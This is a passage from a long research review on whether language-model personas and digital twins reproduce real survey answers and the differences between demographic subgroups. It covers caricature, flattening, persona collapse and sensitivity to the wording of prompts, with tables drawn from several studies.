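| Average individual error | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation across people | – | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Difference between group averages | 2 | 2 | 1 |

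The full records halve the individual error and raise the correlation, but they also halve the difference between the groups, which the demographic twins had reproduced exactly. If e is a twin's answer minus the real person's answer, the error in the contrast is

$$\text{contrast error}=\bar e_B-\bar e_A,$$

where the bars are averages within each group. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a group, and an error that both groups share cancels between them. What remains is any tendency to be wrong about one group in a way that the model isn't wrong about the other. Better individual accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce that tendency.

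Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found real cases in which the two kinds of success came apart. They compared people and their Twin-2K-500 twins on 12 classic experiments, each with two versions of a task. To measure how well the twins predicted individuals, they first subtracted the average answer for each version:

$$\rho=\operatorname{Corr}\left(Y-E[Y\mid T],\;\hat Y-E[\hat Y\mid T]\right).$$

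Here Y is the person's answer, Ŷ is the twin's, and T is the version they saw. Correctly predicting the average difference in answers between the two versions therefore doesn't improve a twin's score.

In a framing experiment, the wording changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.94, which is fairly close. But the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.003, so the twins' answers were almost no help in predicting who would answer higher or lower than others who saw the same version. On the proportion dominance task, the correlation was 0.260, the highest of the 12 correlations, but the average effect was slightly negative for the twins and positive for people. These effects compare versions of a task rather than groups of people, but differences between groups are calculated the same way.

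Park and colleagues compared demographic groups more directly, measuring 30 differences in how their five experiments affected groups such as Democrats and Republicans or men and women. The differences among the demographic twins were unrelated to the human ones (a correlation of −0.06). With interviews and survey answers, the correlation rose to 0.26, but the twins showed 12 clear differences, 11 of which didn't appear among the participants. This is a weak test, because only two of the 30 human differences were clear, about as many as chance would produce. Each group was again defined by a single trait.

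### Six models and the gap between the parties

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a direct test of whether simulations reproduce a difference between groups. It used a 2020 study by Moore-Berg and colleagues, in which 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated how warmly they felt towards each party and how "evolved and civilized" each was. They also guessed how the other side would answer. Both parties overestimated the hostility in the other side's answers by 23.95 to 37.62 points, depending on the party and measure.

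Six models simulated these answers for 1,387 Democrats and Republicans from Twin-2K-500. One prompt gave only the person's party. Another gave nine common facts: party, ideology, age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, income, region and employment. The third gave a written summary of the person's much longer record. The table shows the average error over the four contrasts, with lower scores being better:

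| Model | Party only | Nine common facts | Summary of the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.09 | 26.47 | 23.68 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.45 | 46.63 | 47.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.70 | 21.78 | 23.86 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.77 | 20.48 | 29.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.09 | 75.46 | 74.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 32.92 | 39.90 | 36.95 |

The summary produced a higher error than the nine facts for three models and a lower error for the other three. The largest change was for Qwen3.8, whose error rose from 20.48 to 29.23. Party alone gave the lowest error for both Llama models and, by a tiny margin, for Qwen3.5. Averaged over all six models, the error was 36.3 with party alone, 38.5 with the nine facts and 39.3 with the summary. These results give no sign that richer personas generally reduce error, but the models differ too much to conclude that richer personas generally increase it.

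Most of the scores are poor. The four human gaps average 30.05 points, so a simulation in which neither party misjudged the other would have an error of 30.05. GPT-4.1-mini and both Llama models had larger errors than that with every prompt. Qwen3.8 with the summary was barely better.

This comparison has two important limits. First, the human answers came from people outside Twin-2K-500, whose participants had not been asked these questions. Some of the error could therefore reflect real differences between the samples or changes in opinion between the surveys. That affects the overall level of error more than the comparison between prompts, although a prompt could still score better by accident. Second, the researchers didn't test the full record. The summary might have omitted something useful, although Peng and colleagues' results suggest that summarising this dataset reduces accuracy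 only slightly when the goal is to predict individuals.

Another part of the study avoids the mismatch between samples, because the models simulated the original 1,056 participants. GPT-5.4 was best at predicting which individuals would answer higher or lower than others in their party, with a correlation of 0.222 compared with 0.187 for Qwen3.8. But its error on the contrasts between parties was larger, at 23.3 compared with 15.8 for Qwen3.8.

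All of these contrasts are between Democrats and Republicans, two large groups that are covered extensively in models' training data. The study didn't compare Black and white Republicans. To reproduce that contrast, the twins would have to differ correctly by race within one party, and there is less reason to expect a model's general knowledge to help with that.

### Thirty twins are still only thirty people

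Twins of real people can answer questions that nobody has asked those people, but they don't add anyone to the sample, which also limits their use for small subgroups. Even if a model perfectly predicted the answers of thirty Black Republicans, its results would have the same 18-point margin of error as the real answers.

Twins built from real people also add their own errors. In the 19 studies, the twins' average answer differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, even though the samples were large. The average of thirty randomly chosen people would typically miss the true average by about 0.15 standard deviations. So if a researcher can still reach the thirty people, asking them the new question is likely to give a better estimate than asking their twins. Building the twins requires recruiting the people anyway, and Park and colleagues paid each participant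 $60 for the interview and first round of surveys.

When a large survey has already asked a question, its published results may give an even better picture of a group. The average TV between the public 2022 GSS and Park and colleagues' sample was 0.071, compared with 0.106 for their best prompted twins. But the public results were much worse at predicting individuals. Giving everyone the most common 2022 answer matched 56.3% of answers on the same questions, while the best twins matched 71.8%. Researchers may therefore need one method to estimate the distribution of opinion in a group and another to predict which members hold each opinion.

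A small number of new human answers can also correct a simulation. Wang and colleagues used real answers from the Moore-Berg study to estimate each model's error, then adjusted its predictions. With the nine-fact prompt, answers from 115 people reduced GPT-5.4's error from 26.47 to 7.15, a far larger improvement than any change of persona produced. However, the adjusted estimates were often less precise than estimates from the same human answers alone, so most of the improvement came from the human answers.

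*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that uses no interviews or individual training records. The paper reports that, on the kinds of opinion survey it was trained on, the system got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, counting a lack of any difference as half right. A statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, scored 80.9%. On new questions, Opus 5.5 had the lower TV, 0.033 compared with 0.047. These headline figures don't separate intersections from other groups, and the system and the twins above faced different questions, but they show that a model can often predict which of two groups will score higher without information about any particular member of either.

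## Does extra detail exaggerate stereotypes or make groups more alike?

Critics of simulated respondents make two complaints that seem to conflict: that the simulations are stereotypes, and that they all sound alike. Both can be true, because a simulation can go wrong between groups and within them at the same time. In this invented example, three people in group A and three in group B rate their trust in strangers from 0 to 10:

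| | Group A | Group B | Difference between averages | Range within each group | Variance of all six answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 8 | 2 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Caricature | 0, 2, 4 | 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 4 | 11.7 |
| Flattening | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Lost difference | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Caricature and flattening | 3, 3, 3 | 7, 7, 7 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |

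Caricature exaggerates the difference between the groups. Flattening removes the disagreement inside each group but can leave the difference between them intact. When the difference is lost, members of each group still disagree with one another, but the two groups answer alike. The last row combines caricature with flattening, and its overall variance is close to the real one, so a researcher who checked only that variance would see little wrong.

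*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a way to measure caricature. It counted a simulation as a caricature if the text differed recognisably from a simulation of an unspecified person and also exaggerated the persona's defining traits. GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it portrayed political or marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that language models flatten groups because training rewards likely text, which favours a group's most common views. They compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities and found that the models both misportrayed and flattened groups. Neither result establishes what happens when a researcher adds detail to a persona.

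### Thirty-one facts about each of 14,000 Europeans

Suchecki and Florès measured exaggeration and flattening together in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They took 500 European Social Survey respondents from each of 28 countries and built one persona from each person's record, with no model-written text. Every persona had 31 attributes: the country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and 21 personal values, such as how much following rules or caring for nature matters to the person. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, politics, immigration and religion, choosing one option per call.

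The researchers used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 attributes, separately for the people and for each model. To put the results on one scale, they multiplied the share of variance that the regression explained by the relative spread of the answers:

$$\text{explained variance}=R^2\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{simulated answers})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{real answers})}.$$

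On this scale, 1 is the full variance of the real answers to a question. These are the averages over the 15 questions:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Real people who share a profile disagree a lot, so the attributes explain less than a fifth of the variance in their answers. The models' answers varied far too little within a profile, which is flattening, and two to three times too much between profiles. For Gemini, the two errors nearly cancel out, as in the last row of the invented example, so the total spread looks almost realistic.

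Some of the unexplained variation in human answers is inconsistency. But Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for the typical question, inconsistency would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in human answers to account for the gap. That is implausible for an established survey.

Repeating the questions doesn't restore the missing disagreement either. When the researchers asked 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas the same questions three times, the variation between repeats was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the persona doesn't explain.

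### Which differences grow and which shrink

Only some of the extra variation between personas is caricature, in which models exaggerate real differences, for example by making people who are somewhat more religious than average much more religious. The paper's tables allow a rough check because they report how strongly each model's answers rise with the regression's prediction for a real person. By that calculation, about 0.32 of Gemini's 0.617 and 0.20 of GPT-5-mini's 0.468 follow real differences between profiles. The comparable figure for real people is about 0.19. So Gemini somewhat exaggerates the real differences, and GPT-5-mini keeps them at about the right size on average. In both models, roughly half of the variation that the persona explains consists of differences that the regression doesn't find among real people.

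Many of these exaggerations probably come from attributes that sound closely related to the question. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance a persona placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation in answers that the persona explained. Among real Europeans it accounted for 14%, and country mattered most, at 36%.

GPT-5-mini therefore exaggerated the effect of personal values and understated the effect of country in the same personas. Across all 15 questions, personal values explained 0.351 of the variance on the human scale for the model, compared with 0.072 among people, while country explained 0.037, compared with 0.060. The Pew models were similarly uneven, keeping some identities and dropping others.

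The size of the exaggeration also depends on the question. When the question was whether children should learn obedience, persona-driven variation alone exceeded the total variation among real people for both models. When it was interest in politics, both models' answers varied less than real people's. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of personas, compared with 33.2% of the real respondents. One respondent in five was not at all interested, but the models gave that answer for about one persona in a thousand.

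The simulated answers to different questions were also too closely related. To measure this, the researchers used the participation ratio,

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2},$$

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the 15 questions. If all the answers were unrelated, the ratio would be 15, and if they all moved together it would be 1. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini, so the simulated answers span about five dimensions instead of nearly ten. In terms of correlations, a typical pair of questions correlated at about 0.20 among people and at 0.36 to 0.38 in the simulations.

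Inconsistent answers weaken correlations, so human opinion appears to have more dimensions than it does. If human answers had a reliability of 0.7, removing the noise would reduce the human figure to about seven dimensions. The same correction for GPT-5-mini, using the reliability of 0.825 that the researchers measured, would reduce its figure to about four. Human opinion would therefore still have more dimensions than the model's, though it may have fewer than the uncorrected figure suggests.

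### Right about the group, wrong about its members

Suchecki and Florès propose that a model gives the typical answer for a profile instead of the answer of one person who fits it. Imagine five people with identical profiles who rate their trust in others at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, for an average of 5. A model that answers 5 every time gets the average right, but it matches only one of the five people and never produces the distrustful person's 2.

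Answering 5 for each person is reasonable because, given only the profile, that guess has the smallest average squared error. But five identical guesses don't reproduce the variation among five real people. This explains how a simulation can rank countries or parties correctly and still be wrong about any particular respondent.

The data partly fit this account. The researchers used their regression to estimate the typical answer for each profile from the same 31 attributes the models received. These estimates correlated at 0.436 with real people's answers, but at 0.586 with Gemini's and 0.549 with GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers correlated at only 0.279 and 0.259, respectively, with those of the actual person behind each persona. Since the regression predicted people's answers better from the same attributes, the models also made poor use of the information they had.

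The paper's other test is less convincing. After the researchers removed each model's average error on each question, the models' answers were closer to the typical answer than real people's were. The mean squared distances were 0.587 and 0.434 for the two models and 0.808 for real people. But it is easy to score better than real people on this measure, because their answers reflect everything individual about them. Giving everyone the same average answer would score about 0.22, better than either model.

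Without the correction for average error, the average simulated answer was off by 0.44 to 0.50 standard deviations on a typical question, and Gemini's answers were slightly further from the typical answer than people's were. A typical answer can be right for a group, but researchers can't assume that a model will produce the typical answer.

Every persona in the main study had all 31 attributes. The researchers didn't compare shorter lists with longer ones, so none of this is evidence that 31 is too many. They suggest that adding detail may make answers more predictable without capturing what is individual about people, but they didn't test this. They also didn't score intersectional subgroups.

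### What happens when the strongest facts are missing

The closest thing to a test of length is an experiment in which Suchecki and Florès removed facts from 1,000 personas. For each question, they withheld the three attributes that explained most of GPT-5-mini's answers. For life satisfaction, these were self-rated health, main activity and how the person feels about their household income. One version of the prompt left out the three lines, and another kept them but replaced the values with "not recorded". Comparing the two separates the effect of losing information from the effect of a shorter prompt.

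| | All 31 attributes | Three left out | Three "not recorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of answers (people = 1) | 0.613 | 0.428 | 0.420 |
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.427 | 0.230 | 0.219 |
| Share choosing the most common option | 45.1% | 55.0% | 54.8% |

The two versions gave nearly the same results, so the missing information mattered much more than the length of the prompt. Without that information, about half of the persona-driven variation disappeared, and more personas gave the same answer. GPT-5-mini usually gave a common answer when important facts were missing, rather than more varied answers that would have reflected the extra uncertainty.

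With three attributes removed, the model also relied more heavily on the other 28. These explained 0.184 of the variance when the model was given all 31 attributes, but 0.230 when it was given only those 28. In an earlier run that removed one attribute at a time, the second-ranked attribute became the most important in 13 of 15 cases.

The averages combine very different results for individual questions. On loyalty to leaders and life satisfaction, only about a tenth of the persona-driven variation remained. On whether to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, that variation rose by about 20% to 25% because the model began relying on how much the person values new experiences.

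Three relevant attributes made the personas more different from one another, which is evidence against the idea that detail makes simulated people more alike. The researchers didn't report how well the answers matched real people after masking, so the result isn't evidence that the attributes made the answers more accurate. These were also the three attributes that GPT-5-mini used most, so removing three others might have changed very little.

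### Do richer personas move closer together inside the model?

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*. They started with personas that stated only age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background, one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions on topics such as advertising and lifestyle. To get one point per persona, the researchers averaged the model's final-layer activations as it answered. They then measured the average distance between the points.

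In all six models the personas ended up closer together:

| Model | Age and gender | + education | + decision style | + background | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, assistant | 7.81 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, assistant | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 | 29% |
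| Llama-3.2-90B, assistant | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 | 55% |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 5.41 instead of 5.90 for the richest Qwen-72B personas. The lower number matches no row of the results, while 5.90 yields the 58.93% fall that the researchers report, so 5.90 is almost certainly right.)

The researchers use the term "persona manifold collapse" for their claim that rich personas become hard to distinguish, which reduces the diversity of their behaviour. This differs from collapse onto one identity, which concerns the attributes that influence an answer.

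Distance inside a model is weak evidence for that, because points can move closer together without any information disappearing. Suppose a model represents a persona as the average of its attributes, and that the attributes are independent and vary equally. With m attributes, the typical distance between personas is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

If a model simply averaged the attributes, going from two to five would shrink the distances between groups by 37%, even though every combination would still have its own point. In all three base models, the distances shrank by less than that. In the assistant versions they shrank by more, so simple averaging can't explain those results, but about four fifths of the drop came from adding education alone. That looks more like a peculiarity of the bare age-and-gender prompts than a steady loss with each new fact.

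The format of the prompt also changes the distances between personas. Qwen-72B personas with the same facts were 9.94 apart when written as a compact data table and 14.57 apart when written as a short sentence. Lengthening the description to about 2,000 tokens without adding attributes put them 15.39 apart, so length by itself doesn't draw personas together.

The larger problem is that the distances have no human benchmark. Robbani did compare distances inside a model with distances between real groups' answers. Even where the two agreed well, the model's answers reflected little of that information. If distances inside a model can be right while its answers are wrong, a change in the distances can't show by itself that the model's behaviour has become more or less realistic.

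If the distances did track opinions, some contraction would be a bad sign, because the real groups in the Pew data became more distinctive as attributes were added. This is a reason to test the answers directly.

### Do the models separate groups that really disagree?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues did run such a test, and it included true intersections, with groups defined by up to four attributes. They found pairs of groups that disagreed strongly on Pew questions, moral dilemmas or the appeal of websites. They then checked whether the pairs that disagreed most in the human data also disagreed most in the simulations.

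The models often failed to separate the groups with the largest real differences, which is a failure of subgroup contrast. On the websites, the correlation was −0.37 for GPT-4o and between −0.13 and 0.10 for three other models. On the Pew questions it ranged from −0.26 to 0.30, and on the moral dilemmas from −0.30 to 0.09.

However, the design makes a strong correlation hard to find. The researchers selected only pairs with high disagreement, and a correlation weakens when the cases vary less. If the true correlation over all pairs were 0.6, keeping only the 10% of pairs with the most disagreement would reduce it to about 0.3. Groups with four attributes can also be tiny, and small samples can disagree by chance, so selecting for high disagreement partly selects for noise. The paper describes no correction for this. Neither problem is likely to turn a good positive correlation into a clearly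 negative one, but without knowing the number of pairs, it's hard to tell which of the negative results are more than chance.

The test also doesn't compare groups with one attribute against groups with four. It suggests that these models reproduce differences between groups badly, but it doesn't suggest that added detail is the reason.

### Age and gender against detailed customer profiles

In the paper's marketing test, simulated people predicted whether a company's social media post would get high or low engagement, and the researchers averaged their predictions. Across fashion, airlines and technology, the averaged predictions were right 61.80% of the time when personas had only an age and gender. Accuracy was 52.66% with automatically generated customer profiles and 50.74% with profiles written for the specific brand, only slightly better than the 49.9% for a model with no persona.

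A simple persona can clearly outperform an elaborate one, but the two sets of personas differ in more than their level of detail. GPT-5.2 wrote the customer profiles using web searches, so the extra facts came from a model and not from real customers. The profiles also describe the customers a brand wants, while simple personas of different ages and both genders may better resemble everyone who sees a post. Averaging over a more varied set of simulated people could improve the prediction even if each persona were no more realistic.

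Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested descriptions that kept the attributes fixed and changed only the length and format. Accuracy ranged from 53.8% to 63.7% with no trend. That range is about as large as the advantage of the age-and-gender personas over the customer profiles, which casts doubt on the size of that advantage.

On moral dilemmas, adding 1,200 to 1,500 tokens of narrative but no new attributes probably made little difference. Agreement with people fell from 0.82 to 0.78 for the best-matched persona and rose from 0.46 to 0.50 for one of the worst-matched. Because these personas were picked for their high and low scores, we would expect small shifts towards the middle even if the extra text had no effect.

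### Why another study finds personas easier to tell apart

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* reports that detail makes personas more stable and more distinguishable, which seems to contradict the shrinking distances. Bai, Huang and colleagues gave personas a standard test of the Big Five personality traits. A model built some of the personas by adding life experiences, interests and habits to census statistics. Others came from Wikidata entries on fictional characters. As the profiles became more detailed and realistic, each persona's scores became more consistent and easier to tell from those of others, but the gains got smaller.

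The two findings are compatible because they rest on different ideas of distance. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how far apart two personas are. Telling them apart also depends on how much each one varies from one test to the next. If two personas are 10 points apart but each varies by 5, they will often be confused. If they are 6 points apart and each varies by 1, they hardly ever will be. Bai and colleagues used methods such as the Mahalanobis distance, which takes this kind of variation into account:

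$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}S^{-1}(x-y)}.$$

Here x and y are two sets of trait scores, and S describes how much the scores vary, separately and together. A difference counts for more when the scores vary less. Detail can therefore bring personas closer together and still make them easier to identify, if it also makes the scores vary less.

A persona can be easy to identify without being realistic, though. Suchecki and Florès found over-determination, in which a persona's answers follow almost entirely from its description. Such a persona will be very stable and easy to distinguish from others, but real people with the same profile differ from one another, so beyond some point greater stability makes the persona less realistic.

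The paper also compared how the five traits change with age in simulated and real populations, and reports that the match improved with more detail. This is better evidence of realism, but it concerns groups defined by age alone. A simulated population could have the right average at every age even if its 60-year-olds were too similar to each other.

### Too varied or not varied enough?

In the Pew study of intersectional subgroups, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the opposite of flattening. The simulated answers within a group were more varied than the real ones. They measured variety by entropy,

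$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when the options are equally popular. The simulated answers had 0.18 to 0.23 more entropy than the real ones. For scale, that is about the difference between a group that splits (0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05) and one that splits (0.38, 0.30, 0.20, 0.12).

The way the researchers asked for answers explains much of the conflict with other studies. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked the model to distribute 1,000 imagined members of a group across the options. A model that is uncertain how the group divides can assign a sizable share to every option. Suchecki and Florès asked each persona to choose one option. If an uncertain model picks the most likely answer for every similar persona, the minority answers disappear. As described earlier, a model can report a 70 to 30 split correctly and still give the same answer 200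 times in a row. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the most popular option attracted about 46% of simulated answers and 30% of real ones.

Comparisons within the Pew study support this explanation. The distributions were more concentrated than the 1,000-person counts when the model was given one persona per call, or when the probabilities of the answer letters were read directly. Part of the added concentration in the one-persona version is an artefact, because each distribution rested on only about ten answers and would miss rare options by chance. Reading the probabilities involves no such sampling.

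Some of the excess variety may also come from the details of the task. GPT-4o-mini put 5.1% of its simulated respondents in the "refused" category, compared with 0.7% of real respondents. If that category counted towards entropy, it could add about 0.12 on a typical question, or roughly half of the excess. The models also tended to give round numbers such as 25 and 50, which can easily overstate the share of people choosing an unpopular option.

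The choice of measure can reverse the result too. Entropy ignores the order of the options, while variance depends on how far apart the answers are. If half a group answers 2 and half answers 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the variance is 9 and the entropy is 0.69. If the group spreads evenly from 3 to 7, the variance is 2 and the entropy is 1.61. Similarly, in the European data, 43% of Gemini's personas gave the most popular answer on whether most people can be trusted, compared with 19% of people, yet the personas' answers had a larger variance.

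The excess in the Pew data was similar for groups with one, two and three traits. So at least for short lists and this way of asking, adding traits neither flattened the groups nor brought their variety closer to the real level.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe the extra variety as hedging rather than caricature. That fits the answers within a group, but their comparisons between groups show considerable exaggeration. GPT-4o-mini moved single-trait groups too far from its average American in 80% of 429 comparisons. The average distance for party was 0.130, compared with 0.071 among real people, while for race it was 0.080 in both. Some of the excess is probably noise, since repeated runs of the same prompt differed by about 0.119 on the wave where the researchers checked. Hedging within groups and caricature between them can still occur together, because simulated Republicans can disagree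 with one another too much and also be too far from everyone else.

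## How much do the order and wording of attributes change the answers?

"You are a Black Republican" and "You are a Republican who is Black" describe the same people, so a simulation should return the same answers for both. If the answers differ, the wording caused the difference, and a researcher who tries only one version could mistake an effect of the wording for a fact about the group. The risk grows with richer personas, because each added attribute multiplies the number of possible orders and phrasings.

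### Swapping two attributes

Rennard and Xypolopoulos listed attributes in one fixed order throughout their main experiment, so a model that collapsed onto one of two identities might have done so because that identity came first. They tested this by reversing the order for one Pew wave and repeating the comparison between identities. Gemma-2-9B collapsed onto the same identity in 76% of 708 comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 88% of 767.

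Neither model consistently favored the first-listed identity. Gemma kept it 48% of the time in the original order and 52% in the reversed order, while Haiku kept it 46.9% and 54.1% of the time.

These averages can still hide many changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Write u for the share of comparisons in which the same identity survives in both orders, and f for the share in which the first-listed identity survives each time, whichever it is. Adding the two first-position rates counts the first kind of comparison once and the second kind twice:

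$$r_1+r_2=u+2f.$$

For Gemma, the surviving identity changed with the order of attributes in 24% of comparisons. The identity listed first survived in half of these (12% of all comparisons), and the identity listed second survived in the other half. For Haiku, the split was about 6.5% and 5.5%. "Black" might survive only when it comes first on one question and only when it comes second on another, so a researcher can't correct for this by always putting the more important attribute first.

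Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute the changes to near ties, in which the model's errors for the two identities fit its answer about equally well. This is plausible, but some of the changes may have nothing to do with order, because the models' answers vary between runs of the same prompt and that alone could change the result of a near tie. The researchers don't report the rate of change between two runs in the same order for this check, which is the comparison needed to separate the two causes. They also report which identity survived, but not how far the simulated answers moved. In a near tie, the surviving identity could change while the answers stay almost the same.

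They tested three framings of the task on the same two models. The usual prompt cast the model as an expert demographic researcher, one alternative called it a survey response simulator, and another told it to simulate individual people. A single identity explained Gemma's errors best in 74.9%, 74.4% and 72.8% of comparisons under the three framings, and Haiku's in 79.5%, 78.1% and 79.8%. So collapse doesn't depend on the expert role, although the answers for any one group could still change with the framing even when the overall rate is stable.

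Position can matter little when a persona has only two attributes. Suchecki and Florès gave their 31 attributes in a fixed order, so a fact near the top was always far from the question. Life stories can put even more text between a fact and the question. In the economic games described earlier, the persona's party had to be repeated, which would fit an effect of distance from the question, but Moon, Kang and colleagues changed several things at once. Neither study moved a fact to a different place in a long persona and scored the result for an intersectional subgroup.

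### Nine ways to describe the same woman

The wording around the attributes can vary too. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers that simulated people with language models and found three common ways to assign a role and three common ways to signal identity. Crossing them gives nine prompts:

| | Explicit label | Structured label | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
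| Direct | "You are a Hispanic woman" | "You are a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'" | "You are a person named Ms. Garcia" |
| Third person | "Think of a Hispanic woman" | The same labels after "Think of" | The same name after "Think of" |
| Interview | The persona tells an interviewer her gender and race | The same, with survey-style labels | The persona gives her name |

Direct prompts were by far the most common, appearing in 30 of the papers, compared with 14 for the third person and four for interviews. (Some papers used more than one.)

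Lutz and colleagues tested all nine on 15 intersectional subgroups, such as Black women and Asian nonbinary people, by combining five racial or ethnic groups with three genders. Five open-weight models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for these subgroups. The prompts included only the two identities or a name that suggested them, and the models generated all other details.

#### Fewer stereotypes in self-descriptions

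To measure stereotyping, the researchers used the method from *Marked Personas* to count the words that distinguished each group's texts. Interviews and names produced the fewest such words in all five models, and more varied texts in most.

Prompt format had its largest effects on the language of the responses. Some models wrote Hispanic personas' self-descriptions in a language other than English, even though every prompt was in English. OLMo-2-32B did so 98.8% of the time with the third-person explicit prompt, 72.2% with the direct prompt, and 0% with the interview. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, with a slightly higher rate for the explicit interview (12.6%) than for the direct prompt (8.3%).

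Lutz and colleagues wrote two phrasings of every prompt, such as "You are" and "Act as", which let them compare a change of format with a paraphrase. To measure how unequal the counts of distinctive words were across subgroups, they used the standard deviation. For Llama-3.3-70B, switching from direct prompts to interviews reduced the standard deviation by 5.3 words, while switching to the second phrasing changed it by only 0.6. Rephrasing had no statistically significant effect in any of the five models. Trying a few paraphrases of "You are" may therefore be a poor test of how sensitive a simulation is to its prompt.

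Names may reduce stereotypes partly because they are a weaker signal of identity. A model that doesn't recognise Ms. Smalls as Black is less likely to mention resilience, but also less likely to give her the opinions of a Black woman. Models sometimes infer a different identity from the name. For example, one described Mr. Jeanbaptiste, who was meant to be a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Using fewer distinctive words improves simulated self-descriptions, because real people seldom dwell on their race, but a survey simulation needs some of the differences between groups.

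#### A smaller gain on survey answers

For the survey test, the models answered 100 questions from three recent waves of the Pew panel. The data covered only eight of the 15 subgroups: Black, white, Asian and Hispanic men and women. Lutz and colleagues read the probabilities of the answers and computed the average Wasserstein distance from each subgroup's real answers. OLMo-2-7B, the best of the five models, scored as follows, with random answers at 0.25:

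| | Explicit label | Structured label | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Third person | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Interview | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Interviews brought the answers closer when the persona stated her race and gender, but not when she gave only a name. For this model, the figures don't support the paper's general recommendation to use names to improve opinion alignment.

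The improvement was similar across subgroups. With structured labels, the interview reduced the distance from 0.13 to 0.11 for Black women, from 0.14 to 0.11 for Asian men and from 0.17 to 0.14 for white men. Such an even gain could come from more accurate simulation of each intersection or from less extreme answers for everybody. Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases and scored worse than random answers overall, despite often picking the majority's opinion. Any format that made such a model less certain would improve its score, even if it did not simulate Black women's opinions more accurately. Testing the contrasts between subgroups could distinguish the two explanations.

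The direct and third-person prompt templates with labels put race before gender, while the interview templates put gender before race. The interviews also list the other possible answers, such as "White, Black, Asian or Hispanic". So the benefit of the interview could come from its question-and-answer form, the order of the two attributes or the mention of alternatives. Running each format in both orders would separate the effect of form from the effect of order.

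### When wordings agree on the answers but not on the groups

Simulated answers can seem stable across wordings even when the differences between groups change. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of telling a model about a user's identity. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed either in the system prompt, which holds general instructions, or in the user's own message. The other two used earlier chatbot conversations, written by real people or generated by a model, that never stated the person's demographics.

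In this study, seven models advised the user rather than answering as the user. They judged medical claims and personal conflicts, wrote about political issues and answered questions about subjects such as legal rights and salaries. The ten personas each had one trait, such as being Hispanic or over 55, so the study didn't test intersections. It shows how much the evidence for a difference between groups depends on the cue used to signal a trait, but it doesn't measure how well a simulation matches a group's opinions.

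Results under different cues were strongly correlated (0.91 to 0.96), but the number of significant differences between groups varied widely. Out of 24 pairings of a task with an attribute (age, gender or race), names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in one, real conversations in nine, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20.

The two findings are compatible because the correlations cover all tasks and questions. Most of the variation in answers comes from the questions themselves. Suppose five yes-or-no questions get yes about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. With one wording, group A is two points above each of these figures and group B two points below. With another wording, the groups swap places on every question. The rank correlation between the two sets of ten results is still

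$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times10}{10\,(10^2-1)}\approx0.94,$$

even though every difference between the groups has reversed.

Some real differences reversed when the cue changed. Weeber and colleagues found that explicit labels and conversation histories often put Black and white personas in opposite orders for accuracy on personal conflicts and stances on political issues. Another cue produced exactly the same significant differences as real conversations in only two of the nine combinations where real conversations produced any.

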